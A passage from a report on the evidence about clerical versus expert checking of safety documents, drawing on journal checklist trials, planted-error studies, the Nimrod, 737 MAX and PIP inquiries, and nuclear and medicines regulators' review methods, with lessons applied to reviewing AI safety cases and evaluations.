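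No manuscript in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one part clearly improved, the description of how the animals were kept, which appeared in 74.1% of manuscripts in the checklist group and 52.1% in the other. Authors in the checklist group were no more likely to say whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment. Keeping them from knowing is one of the main safeguards against bias. The checklist also added three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

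Of the 332 manuscripts in the checklist group, 301 (91%) came with a completed form. A clerk who only confirmed that the form was on file would have passed all 301, although the typical manuscript left out more than half of what the guidelines asked for. Nobody at the journal compared the forms with the manuscripts. In terms of the five depths, IICARus tested a check of presence. It provides little evidence about a check of consistency, in which someone turns to page 7 to see whether the sample size is explained there.

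Some evidence suggests that the second kind of check would have found many problems. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a survey of animal research, includes only three publications that came with a completed checklist, and it found that the claims on the checklists did not match what the papers reported. A larger study, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), tested the check itself on about 120 reports of randomised trials. Early-career researchers with some training and an online tool based on CONSORT spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. The study suggests that junior reviewers could check the reporting first and leave senior reviewers free for harder questions, but notes that this arrangement still needs to be evaluated.

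Giving the clerical work to senior reviewers seems to achieve less. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly and asked them to check each one. In the first trial, 243 published reports of randomised trials adequately reported 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (−2.6 to 8.0). In the second, on 178 published plans for trials, the difference was 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). The trials were large enough to make a big benefit unlikely, but they measured the published articles, so reviewers may have noticed omissions that authors then failed to fix.

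Together, these results suggest that a checklist has more effect when someone is specifically assigned to compare it with the document. Hair and colleagues also cite work on ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved relative to comparison journals after the publisher made a checklist compulsory. That comparison was not randomised, but it is a reason not to conclude from IICARus that compulsory checklists never work.

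IICARus also casts doubt on how repeatable such checks are. Two assessors scored each manuscript on 108 questions after passing a training test. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed slightly less often than chance on whether the manuscript explicitly specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Both are yes-or-no questions, but an assessor can answer the second only by understanding how the experiment worked. A checklist can therefore require a good deal of technical review without appearing to, and a clerk's answers to those items may be close to random.

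### How many serious errors experts miss

The trials described so far measured how much a document improved. Several experiments at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested reviewers more directly by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers found.

The largest experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), tested 607 of a journal's reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper and only about three in the paper on which they did best. Some reviewers had face-to-face training between papers and others took a self-taught course, but neither made much difference. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) had found a similar result with 221 reviewers, who commented on an average of two weaknesses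 in a test paper. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or making reviewers sign their reports did not help.

These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that none of the 300 reviewers in one such test had spotted more than five of the eight errors he had inserted. One of the 300 replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that he had told the journal the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. He had listed three of the flaws and offered to go through the rest. A researcher counting errors would give him three out of eight, even though his review gave the editors all the information they needed to decide whether to publish.

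Whether that defence works for a safety case depends on how many flaws the case has. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, so a reviewer had about a 29% chance of finding any given one. If a safety case has nine serious flaws and a reviewer finds each with that probability, independently of the others, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough to stop a release. If the case has a single fatal flaw, the reviewer has a 71% chance of missing it.

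The second situation is a problem for the earlier Bayesian example, in which the technical reviewer passed 30% of flawed cases. If the reviewer instead passes 71% of them, and still passes 90% of sound ones, a pass raises the probability that a case is sound from 80% to about 83%, compared with 81% for the clerical check. Hiring an expert who only reads the document, and reads it as these reviewers did, would therefore be expensive for a gain of two percentage points over the clerical check.

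On the same assumptions, at least one of three reviewers would find a given error about 64% of the time, and it would take seven reviewers to get past 90%. Adding reviewers would help less if some errors are hard for everyone to see. It may be better to choose reviewers carefully, because they seem to differ a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing that retells the Schroter experiment, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If the reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had not affected their chance of finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. Editors can recognise some of this difference. In another test, 124 reviewers read a fictitious manuscript, and those whom the editors rated highly reported about twice as many flaws as the others.

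The Bayesian calculation needs the rate at which reviewers fail sound papers. The planted-error studies could not measure this rate because every test paper contained errors, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored very well.

### Safety arguments and language models

These experiments used research papers and human reviewers, so they don't answer Rae's questions about safety arguments. An explicit tree of claims might make it easier to notice that a side claim is missing, but a neat diagram with evidence attached to every branch might also make a weak step look supported. The journal trials don't show which effect is larger, because research papers don't set out their arguments as trees of claims. The trials also don't show how much worse reviewers do when someone has told them to expect a safe system.

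Graydon and Holloway's work is closer in subject, but they tested formulas for confidence rather than people. To test people, a researcher would have to give reviewers one set of safety cases with known flaws and another set without them, and not tell the reviewers which was which. The second set matters because of the problem with the *BMJ* papers. It is also harder to assemble, since few people could say with confidence that a frontier AI safety case has no serious flaw.

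The same design would suit language models, which could either help with a checklist or act as a reviewer. The early-career researchers with their online tool are a good comparison for a model that helps with a checklist. A useful model would read page 7 and report what is missing, rather than repeat the mistake in IICARus by confirming an item because the developer wrote "see page 7" on the form. If the model acts as a reviewer, the researcher would count both the planted flaws it finds and its objections to sound cases. As with the models that Barrett and colleagues used in place of experts, agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy, so ten runs of one model shouldn't count as ten reviewers until someone has shown that the runs miss different things.

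### What carries over to AI documents

The IICARus result carries over most easily to AI evaluations and safety cases. A developer's compliance team is under the same pressure as researchers submitting a paper, because both want approval and must complete a form to get it. A regulator that collects completed forms without comparing them with the evaluation reports should expect to learn as little as *PLOS ONE* did from its checklists. The comparison doesn't require a senior expert if a trained junior reviewer can answer the items reliably.

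The figures for expert review are harder to apply to AI safety cases. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and fit reviewing around their jobs. In one trial in the 2016 meta-analysis, the average review took just under two hours. A paid team with several weeks and the right to question the developer ought to find more than 29% of the serious errors in a safety case, though none of these experiments shows how much more. But the team's task may also be harder, because medical reviewers were reading familiar kinds of study with long-established methods, while someone reviewing an AI evaluation may have to judge a test that nobody had used before this year.

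The larger difference is that the reviewers saw only the papers. The *BMJ*'s planted errors were all there, where a careful enough reader could find them. Journal reviewers rarely see the raw data, unlike the medicines regulators that re-analyse trial results, so the experiments tested only how well reviewers check a paper's argument. They didn't test whether reviewers can find errors like the 45 broken runs in the invented report, which appeared only in the logs. A journal trial in which every reviewer sees only the manuscript also can't measure how many more errors reviewers find when they can open the underlying record.

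## Inquiries into failures where the safety documents had been approved

Unlike the journal reviewers, accident investigators can open the files, question the people who signed them, and compare what a checker looked at with what was there to find. Investigators and courts have done this for a British military aircraft, an American airliner and a French breast implant. In all three cases, a checker with a formal duty to check the product or its safety case had approved it.

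### RAF Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded minutes after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out how the Ministry of Defence had satisfied itself that the aircraft was safe. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in 2009. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, his inquiry lasted some 20 months and covered many thousands of documents.

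Military regulations had required safety cases only since September 2002, when the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, and a project team at the ministry wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* criticises QinetiQ for never clarifying what that role involved. Haddon-Cave expected QinetiQ at least to check that BAE had classified the risks properly and given evidence for the measures meant to reduce them.

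QinetiQ signed off BAE's work after seeing a presentation, without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session, and that QinetiQ's representative was poorly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. The ministry's team also signed without reading the reports carefully, and it never properly appointed the safety adviser who should have audited the case.

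BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague suggestion of further work. Hazard H73, which was both open and unclassified, was the risk of a fire starting at a duct that carried very hot air close to the fuel system. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended it with a cooling system in about 1979, and added a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not say how many hazards remained open.

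Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish", and that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. His report criticises ten individuals by name, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes. The safety case took four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

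A clerk with no knowledge of ducts could have stopped the sign-off in 2004 by opening the reports and counting the hazards marked "Open", which would have shown that the work was unfinished. QinetiQ's check was shallower than a clerical one, which would at least have included reading the documents.

But counting the outstanding hazards would soon have stopped working, because the ministry's team rated them after everyone had signed. It rated H73, the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft, "Tolerable". A clerk who checked the list after that would have found a rating beside H73. To see that the rating was wrong, someone had to ask whether fuel could reach the hot duct and what would happen if it did.

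An engineer who asked this would probably have caught the fault. The wreckage was mostly lost, and investigators disagreed about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking coupling, and he rejected the coroner's finding. But he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, so a reviewer would not have needed to predict the right leak. The same kind of duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which gave a warning while the safety case was still being written.

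Still, the rating of H73 was a technical judgement, made by people who had the reports and the responsibility. If they already believed the aircraft was safe, a longer review might have given them more reasons for the same conclusion. Leveson worries about this kind of confirmation bias, and the Nimrod is a better example of it than most of those raised in the mailing-list debate.

The main cause of the failure seems to have been that nobody with the authority to refuse a signature was willing to read the reports, though QinetiQ and the ministry could have done so. BAE's lack of candour contributed, but only because nobody checked what BAE told them against what BAE had written. QinetiQ was a separate company with an independent role, and Haddon-Cave still called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". The ministry had also made it harder for staff to prioritise this reading. Its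 logistics organisation was pursuing a 20% cut in output costs over five years, and *The Nimrod Review* describes how the resulting reorganisations distracted staff from airworthiness.

### Haddon-Cave's criticisms of safety cases

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave repeated a dozen faults that he had found in military safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's. The documents were too long, hard to understand and far too expensive for the risks, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft and usually with little help from the crews who flew and repaired it. For older aircraft, they dug out design papers from decades earlier and ignored the effects of age. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and then the document sat on a shelf.

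The remaining two faults are about clerical work. Some safety cases existed only for compliance, and their format was so mechanical that secretaries at consultancies had written a few of them. Audits also tended to examine the process that had produced a safety case instead of its substance. Such an audit could have confirmed that the Nimrod's case had three phases, an independent adviser and a handover meeting.

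Haddon-Cave found the same complaint in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A former railway inspector, Major Holden, told that inquiry that auditors had tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Holden thought that some auditors lacked the skill and that others believed a compliance audit was all anyone required of them. Training helps the first group, but the second needs different instructions.

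This is testimony from experienced people, not a count, so it doesn't establish what share of safety cases had these faults. It still gives some support to Power's account of auditing, which is a general argument about organisations, because Holden and Haddon-Cave were describing particular audits they knew about.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would describe how they control risks instead of assuming safety. A short document is easier to read, but it gives a reviewer less to test unless it refers to the records behind it. Lord Cullen had suggested that safety cases should name the methods used and say where to find the details.

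Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator or the armed services to draw up the cases in-house, and the regulator to own them. This is harder to reconcile with the thorough independence in regulation and auditing that he insists on in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). A regulator that owns a risk case has some reason to find it sound, so someone else would still have to challenge it. He seems to have relied partly on culture to provide that challenge. He wanted people at every level to ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?", and he warned that compliance can be a comfort blanket that keeps attention on the process instead of the problem.

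### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in March 2017. After the crashes it brought together specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

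The FAA had to decide whether the MAX met the safety regulations. Because Boeing had applied for a change to the certificate of an earlier 737, the rules only required reviewers to assess the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. A small FAA office supervised the unit and kept some decisions for itself.

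These checkers looked at a large and fragmented set of documents. Information about MCAS, a new software function that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, was spread across them, and no document submitted to the FAA evaluated the function as a whole. Boeing had first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later modified it to act at low speed as well, which the panel said changed it from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

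The panel found that Boeing had not revised parts of the certification documents to match the new design. The two main hazard analyses were not consistently updated either. Nobody assessed how the change might affect the flight deck or the crew's workload. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

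MCAS activated in both accidents, and the crews did not respond as Boeing's hazard analysis had assumed. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately correct the aircraft's trim, the setting that keeps the nose steady without constant effort.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed aircraft, and that the process worked for individual changes but not for their combined effects. It warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because regulations can't cover every way that complex systems interact. It did not object to delegation itself, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate, and that the FAA may have had too few specialists on the project. There were also reports of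 undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf.

These findings have limits. The FAA set the panel's remit and supplied some of its members, though none of them had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel spent two weeks on the compliance documents that Boeing held. Its recommendations are the views of individual members, not a consensus.

A deeper review would probably have caught the change to MCAS. Even a consistency check might have, if the checker had compared the version of MCAS in the hazard analyses with the current design itself, rather than with another document that could also be out of date. A clerk could then have reported the mismatch, and an engineer could have worked out why a stronger MCAS mattered. The same check can be used on AI safety cases, since a developer may change a model's tools or training after writing one.

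The assumption about pilots would have been harder for a reviewer to catch, because Boeing had taken it from the FAA's own guidance. An expert who judged the analysis against accepted practice could reasonably have approved it. Finding the problem would probably have required putting ordinary pilots in a simulator with several alarms going off at once, without telling them what was about to fail. Until someone does that kind of work, a technical reviewer can apply a standard correctly and still approve a dangerous design. The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine its standards on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to failures.

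Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft but were not independent, while some of the FAA's independent staff had limited experience with key parts of the design. The panel also noted that the FAA had very few human-factors specialists, who were best placed to question the assumption about pilots.

Accounts differ on how far Boeing's lack of candour was to blame. Roll Call reported that the panel's findings showed Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators. The panel's chair was more cautious in the covering letter, raising but not answering the question of whether inadequate communication was partly responsible. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training evaluation group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. The admission makes lack of candour a larger part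 of the explanation than the panel could have known in 2019, at least for the training decisions. It doesn't explain the out-of-date hazard analyses, which Boeing's own delegated engineers could have checked.

### PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell the implants in the European Union, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess medical devices and that the manufacturer pays. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

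TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making implants to a consistent standard, and examined the file describing the implant's design, as the EU directive of the time required. Between 1998 and 2008 it also visited PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It did not examine PIP's business records in those years, and it did not have the implants tested.

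In 2010, the French regulator discovered that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in the design file. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland, and a court in Marseille convicted him of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the unapproved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

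On 16 February 2017, the EU court ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

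The French courts took longer and disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015, finding that the company had met its obligations. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the appeal ruling in October 2018, and in May 2021 the court of appeal in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The judges could examine the whole history and still disagreed about whether the certifier had done enough, which suggests that its duty was unclear while it was doing the work.

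The EU court's rule is a reasonable way to limit cost. But a certifier has to look further only when it sees signs of trouble, and it doesn't have to open the records most likely to contain them. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to concentrate on AI results near a threshold has the same weakness.

More expertise would not have helped TÜV Rheinland much in examining the documents. An expert chemist could have read the design file and correctly concluded that the gel it described was suitable. But the file was wrong about what was in the implants, so the chemist would have needed to test an implant, preferably one bought from a hospital rather than chosen by PIP.

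Checking the invoices would have been easier. Someone with no medical training could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, and asked the supplier to confirm the purchases in case PIP had altered its copies. This work is clerical, but it examines the underlying records, which shows that a check can be thorough without requiring much technical skill. Similarly, if a developer wants to deceive, a clerk who compares the version identifiers of a tested AI model and a released one has to get at least one of them from a source outside the developer's control.

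The main cause was PIP's fraud, and the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, allowed it to continue by taking a narrow view of its job. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland's fee, as clients of every notified body do, but that alone doesn't show that the fee affected its conduct. TÜV Rheinland could have asked to see the records and didn't, so the problem was more its choice of what to examine than a refusal of access. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices later made unannounced visits compulsory.

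### What failures cannot show about checking

The Nimrod case proves that an independent adviser can sign a safety case without reading it, and the PIP case proves that a certifier can approve a quality system for years while the factory uses the wrong material. Neither case shows how often this happens, because public inquiries are held only after failures.

The letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review of the 737 MAX gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in that record. The process that approved the MAX had therefore approved many aircraft that flew safely, and someone who read only about the MAX would get a much worse impression of it. But the safety record doesn't show that checking documents was enough, since certification also includes flight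 tests and engineering review, and many other things also prevent accidents.

A product that has not failed may also have been badly checked, so counting accidents misses some flawed safety cases. XV230 flew for decades with a dangerous duct, and for most of that time its record would have made any approval look justified. Human Factors 101 similarly notes that someone looking only at past incidents could have called the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform safe on the day before their disasters.

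Inquiries also can't show whether clerical checking or technical review works better unless someone knows how often each is used. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 products, 900 after a clerical check and 100 after a technical review, and 1% of each group later fail. The two kinds of check performed equally well, but nine of the ten failures followed a clerical check, so readers of the inquiry reports could easily conclude that clerical checks are nine times as dangerous. If the technical reviews were reserved for the riskiest products, the equal failure rate might mean that the technical reviewers did a better job.

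Hindsight is a further problem. Haddon-Cave knew that the fire had started at the duct, and the panel knew that MCAS had been active in both crashes. A reviewer in 2004 or 2016 had to pick those hazards out from all the others, with limited time and no crash to guide them. Even if an engineer who studied H73 would have seen the danger, it is hard to say how many other hazards they would have studied first, or how many safe designs they would have sent back. After an accident, almost any review that missed the cause can look superficial, so failures of technical review may be recorded as box-ticking.

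The three cases here are not a representative sample of approvals. Governments commission large inquiries when many people have died or the public is angry, and these cases are well known partly because the approvals looked so bad afterwards. A regulator could estimate the failure rate better by choosing approved cases at random, including ones where nothing has gone wrong, and giving a second team the full records without saying how the products had performed. The regulator would then count the serious flaws the team found and the sound cases it wrongly rejected.

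## How nuclear, medical and automotive assurance divide the work

No large regulator has the staff to re-examine every product in full, so nuclear and medical regulators ration their experts' time. They first check quickly whether an application is complete enough to review, and experts then decide which parts to examine closely. Makers of cars and industrial control systems instead follow standards that specify who may check what.

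### Checking whether a review can start

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear power plant in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff first carry out an acceptance review, which decides whether the application goes forward. According to the NRC's *Draft RG 1.206 C.2.4* (2016), they have 60 days to judge whether the application is complete and technically sufficient. It is complete if it includes everything the rules require, which staff check using a checklist. It is technically sufficient if it has enough scope and depth for the detailed review to finish on a predictable schedule.

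The completeness check is clerical. Judging technical sufficiency takes an engineer, but the judgement is narrower than in a full technical review. An engineer can see, for example, that an applicant has described its cooling analysis in enough detail to check, without yet knowing whether the analysis is right. The Commission directed NRC staff to add this judgement to the completeness check.

In guidance on licence changes, the NRC warns that it may ask further questions after accepting an application for review. NRC staff accepted Oklo's application for a small reactor in June 2020, but the NRC denied it in January 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the classification of its safety systems. The acceptance review is supposed to find such gaps early, so the case shows that experts can misjudge technical sufficiency.

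The NRC bases its licensing decision largely on the detailed technical review, which takes far longer than the acceptance review. NuScale, another reactor company, submitted a design at the end of 2016. The staff accepted it in March 2017 and finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, so the technical review took more than 15 times as long. Applicants pay for this time, at $317 per staff hour in fiscal year 2024.

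The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates clerical checking from technical review more clearly for medical devices. Most devices that need its clearance go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Within 15 days, FDA staff use a checklist to decide whether the submission is administratively complete, and if it isn't, they tell the manufacturer what is missing. Under the agency's principles, reproduced in the consultancy ProPharma Group's *FDA Guidance*, staff should not base acceptance on a substantive review. Acceptance also does not affect the later decision on equivalence, according to the law firm AGG's *Checklists and Guidance from FDA on the Acceptance Criteria for 510(k) Submissions*.

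A clerical check used this way avoids its main weakness in the earlier Bayesian example. At the FDA and the NRC, passing the check only admits an application to technical review, so it doesn't matter much that most flawed applications pass. The check is useful if it stops experts from spending weeks on a submission with a missing chapter.

The technical stage can also be narrower than its name suggests. A 510(k) reviewer compares a device with an older one, so a flaw that both share may go unnoticed. An AI developer makes the same kind of comparison when it argues that its new model is no more dangerous than its last one. For the riskiest devices, the FDA requires premarket approval, in which it judges the evidence of safety and effectiveness directly. In fiscal year 2025 the standard fee was $540,783 for premarket approval and $24,335 for a 510(k). These fees are only a rough guide to the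 difference in work, because Congress fixed the ratio between them and they cover just part of the agency's costs.

### How British nuclear inspectors sample a safety case

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) seldom read a safety case in full. According to *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), they review the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, then spend most of their effort on parts that are especially significant, new or uncertain. They may also sample less significant parts.

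Dallas recommends "deep thin slice" sampling, in which an inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it down through several layers of references to the technical basis of the claim. If time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples instead of making each one shallower. Three or four are enough for most inspections of a plant. The inspector should choose the samples unless there is an overriding reason to let the operator do so, in which case the inspector must make sure that the operator can't pick favourable ones. When a sample reveals a weakness, the inspector takes more samples and checks them only for that weakness, to see how widespread it is.

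Suppose an inspector reads four randomly chosen sections of a long safety case and always notices a weakness in the sections they read. If the weakness affects half the sections in the case, the inspector will find it about 94% of the time. If it affects only one section in 20, the figure is about 19%. Sampling a few sections is therefore a good way to find careless work throughout a case, but it will probably miss a single fatal error.

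The calculation also supports the rule about depth. In the *BMJ* experiment described earlier, reviewers noticed about 29% of the major errors in the first paper. If a hurried inspector notices the widespread weakness in only 29% of the affected sections, four samples reveal it about 47% of the time and eight reveal it about 71% of the time. Four careful samples do better than eight hurried ones. Real inspectors don't choose at random, so they should do better than this where they know which hazards matter, and worse where a serious hazard is in a part that looks routine.

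Dallas also advises inspectors to work out what they expect a good submission to cover before they read much of it. A reader who starts with the operator's document tends to accept its scope and may not notice what it leaves out. The method partly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because the inspector can compare the operator's account with a separate one. Dallas gives no figures on how often the method works.

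Several of ONR's other practices address problems that appeared in the accident inquiries. Inspectors should check claims against the plant itself, because the paperwork may describe a state that the operator never achieved. When an operator offers only a spoken assurance on a point central to the case, the inspector should ask for evidence. For lesser points an assurance may be enough, but the record should name the person who gave it. ONR also rates each formal submission green, amber or red based on its condition when it arrived. Major corrections made to the case during the review don't improve the rating, and ONR follows up on why the operator's internal checks missed the problems.

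ONR expects the operator to own the safety case. In its guide to safety cases, ONR also identifies the operator as the main user, because staff need the safety case to run the plant safely. It asks operators to disclose where they have used artificial intelligence to draft the text or carry out safety analysis, and to oversee the output.

### Regulators who run the numbers themselves

NRC staff sometimes go beyond the applicant's documents and run their own confirmatory calculations for results that matter to safety or leave little margin. They use computer programs such as TRACE, which models the flow of coolant and heat, and MELCOR, which models severe accidents. If the applicant's program and the NRC's program give similar answers, the result is less likely to come from an error in either one.

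Such a calculation is usually not fully independent, because the staff take inputs such as pipe dimensions and fuel properties from the applicant. If the applicant has described a valve wrongly, both programs may model the wrong valve and produce matching results. The programs' predictions also have to be checked against experiments. Engineers have compared them with measurements from test facilities, which is why a result from TRACE counts as evidence about a reactor that nobody has built.

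Medicines regulators can check the data as well as the calculation. The FDA routinely receives a record for each patient in a clinical trial, and its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis or try a different one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied more on the company's own account. In 2022, it described its clinical assessment as based mainly on clinical summaries and study reports. Companies send some patient records, but often as PDF listings, which the EMA admits can hinder analysis.

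A reviewer with access to the full records can still be wrong. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, read patient files from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that the investigators had handled heart problems in ways that favoured the drug. At the FDA's request, the manufacturer had a research institute at Duke University classify the events again. Duke's results were close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. Nobody could have raised Marciniak's serious doubt from the published article, and settling it took a second examination of the records.

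The EMA began testing a similar approach in September 2022. Companies that volunteered sent patient-level data with their applications, and national regulators, EMA staff or contractors could analyse it. The pilot had taken in five applications by December 2023. EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, found that 83% of the participants surveyed saw some added value for assessment. They thought the data helped them understand the evidence and would reduce the number of questions for the company. The report found no sign that the extra work had impaired assessments, but it found that regulators needed more people with skills in statistics and programming.

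These are the opinions of people who took part, and the companies had volunteered. The report gives no count of decisions that changed because a regulator had seen the data. Busa, writing for the industry association PHUSE, relays one case described by the drug company Genentech. Genentech sent the EMA a package of data and code that it had originally built for the FDA, and the reviewers confirmed its results and asked no further questions.

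The participants thought statistical analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks, so their regulators plan to vary the depth of analysis. Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025) reports that ten applications had joined the pilot by June 2025 and suggests reserving the fuller statistical work for selected complex applications or for companies that don't cooperate. The regulators plan to move from the pilot to routine submission of patient-level data between 2026 and 2028 (HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group, *Data and AI in medicines regulation*, 2026), which the trade publication Pink Sheet calls "US-style" submission.

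The EMA has tried handing some clerical work to companies. In the pilot described in its *Revamp pilot report* (2026), applicants filled in the factual sections of the assessors' reports to save the assessors time. The exchange is worthwhile if assessors spend that time on patient data. But they must still check the company's entries against the evidence, or the regulator's report will just repeat the company's claims.

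### What re-analyses of trials found

Researchers outside the regulators have also reanalysed trial data, with very different results. Ebrahim and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched the medical literature and found 37 re-analyses that addressed the same question as the original trial. Thirteen of them (35%) reached a different conclusion about whom doctors should treat. Nine concluded that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different patients.

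People tend to re-analyse a trial when they already doubt it or have a new idea about its data, and a surprising result is easier to publish, so we can't infer that a third of all trials would give a different answer if someone checked them. Many of the 37 re-analyses also changed the statistical method or the definition of the outcome, so a different answer doesn't always mean that the original authors made a mistake. Entirely independent authors carried out only five of the 37.

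Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, avoided this selection by requesting data from all 37 eligible trials in two journals that required authors to share it. They received usable data from 17. They repeated each analysis as the article described it and fully reproduced 14. In two others they found errors that did not change the conclusion, and one article gave too little detail for them to try.

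Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, drew a random sample of 62 studies that had supported European drug approvals. They received patient data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. The researcher who re-analysed each study worked from its protocol and data without seeing the company's report, so the published results couldn't influence how the re-analysis was done. The original conclusions held for all ten studies.

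Between them, these two projects obtained 27 usable datasets and overturned no conclusions. That is reassuring about the trials whose data arrived, though ten out of ten is a small sample, compatible with a true rate as low as about 72% by the Wilson method. The trials whose data never arrived are more worrying, because companies and researchers may be slower to share data they are less sure of. Neither project could check this. A regulator is in a stronger position because it can refuse an application that comes without the data.

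Even a successful re-analysis leaves much of the record unchecked. Naudet and colleagues say they mostly received data that the original team had already cleaned and prepared for analysis. If that team had wrongly excluded patients or misclassified a heart attack, the repeated calculation could still match the article. Marciniak was looking for this kind of error when he opened the patient files. Similarly, someone who recounted the successes in the invented AI report would miss the broken runs.

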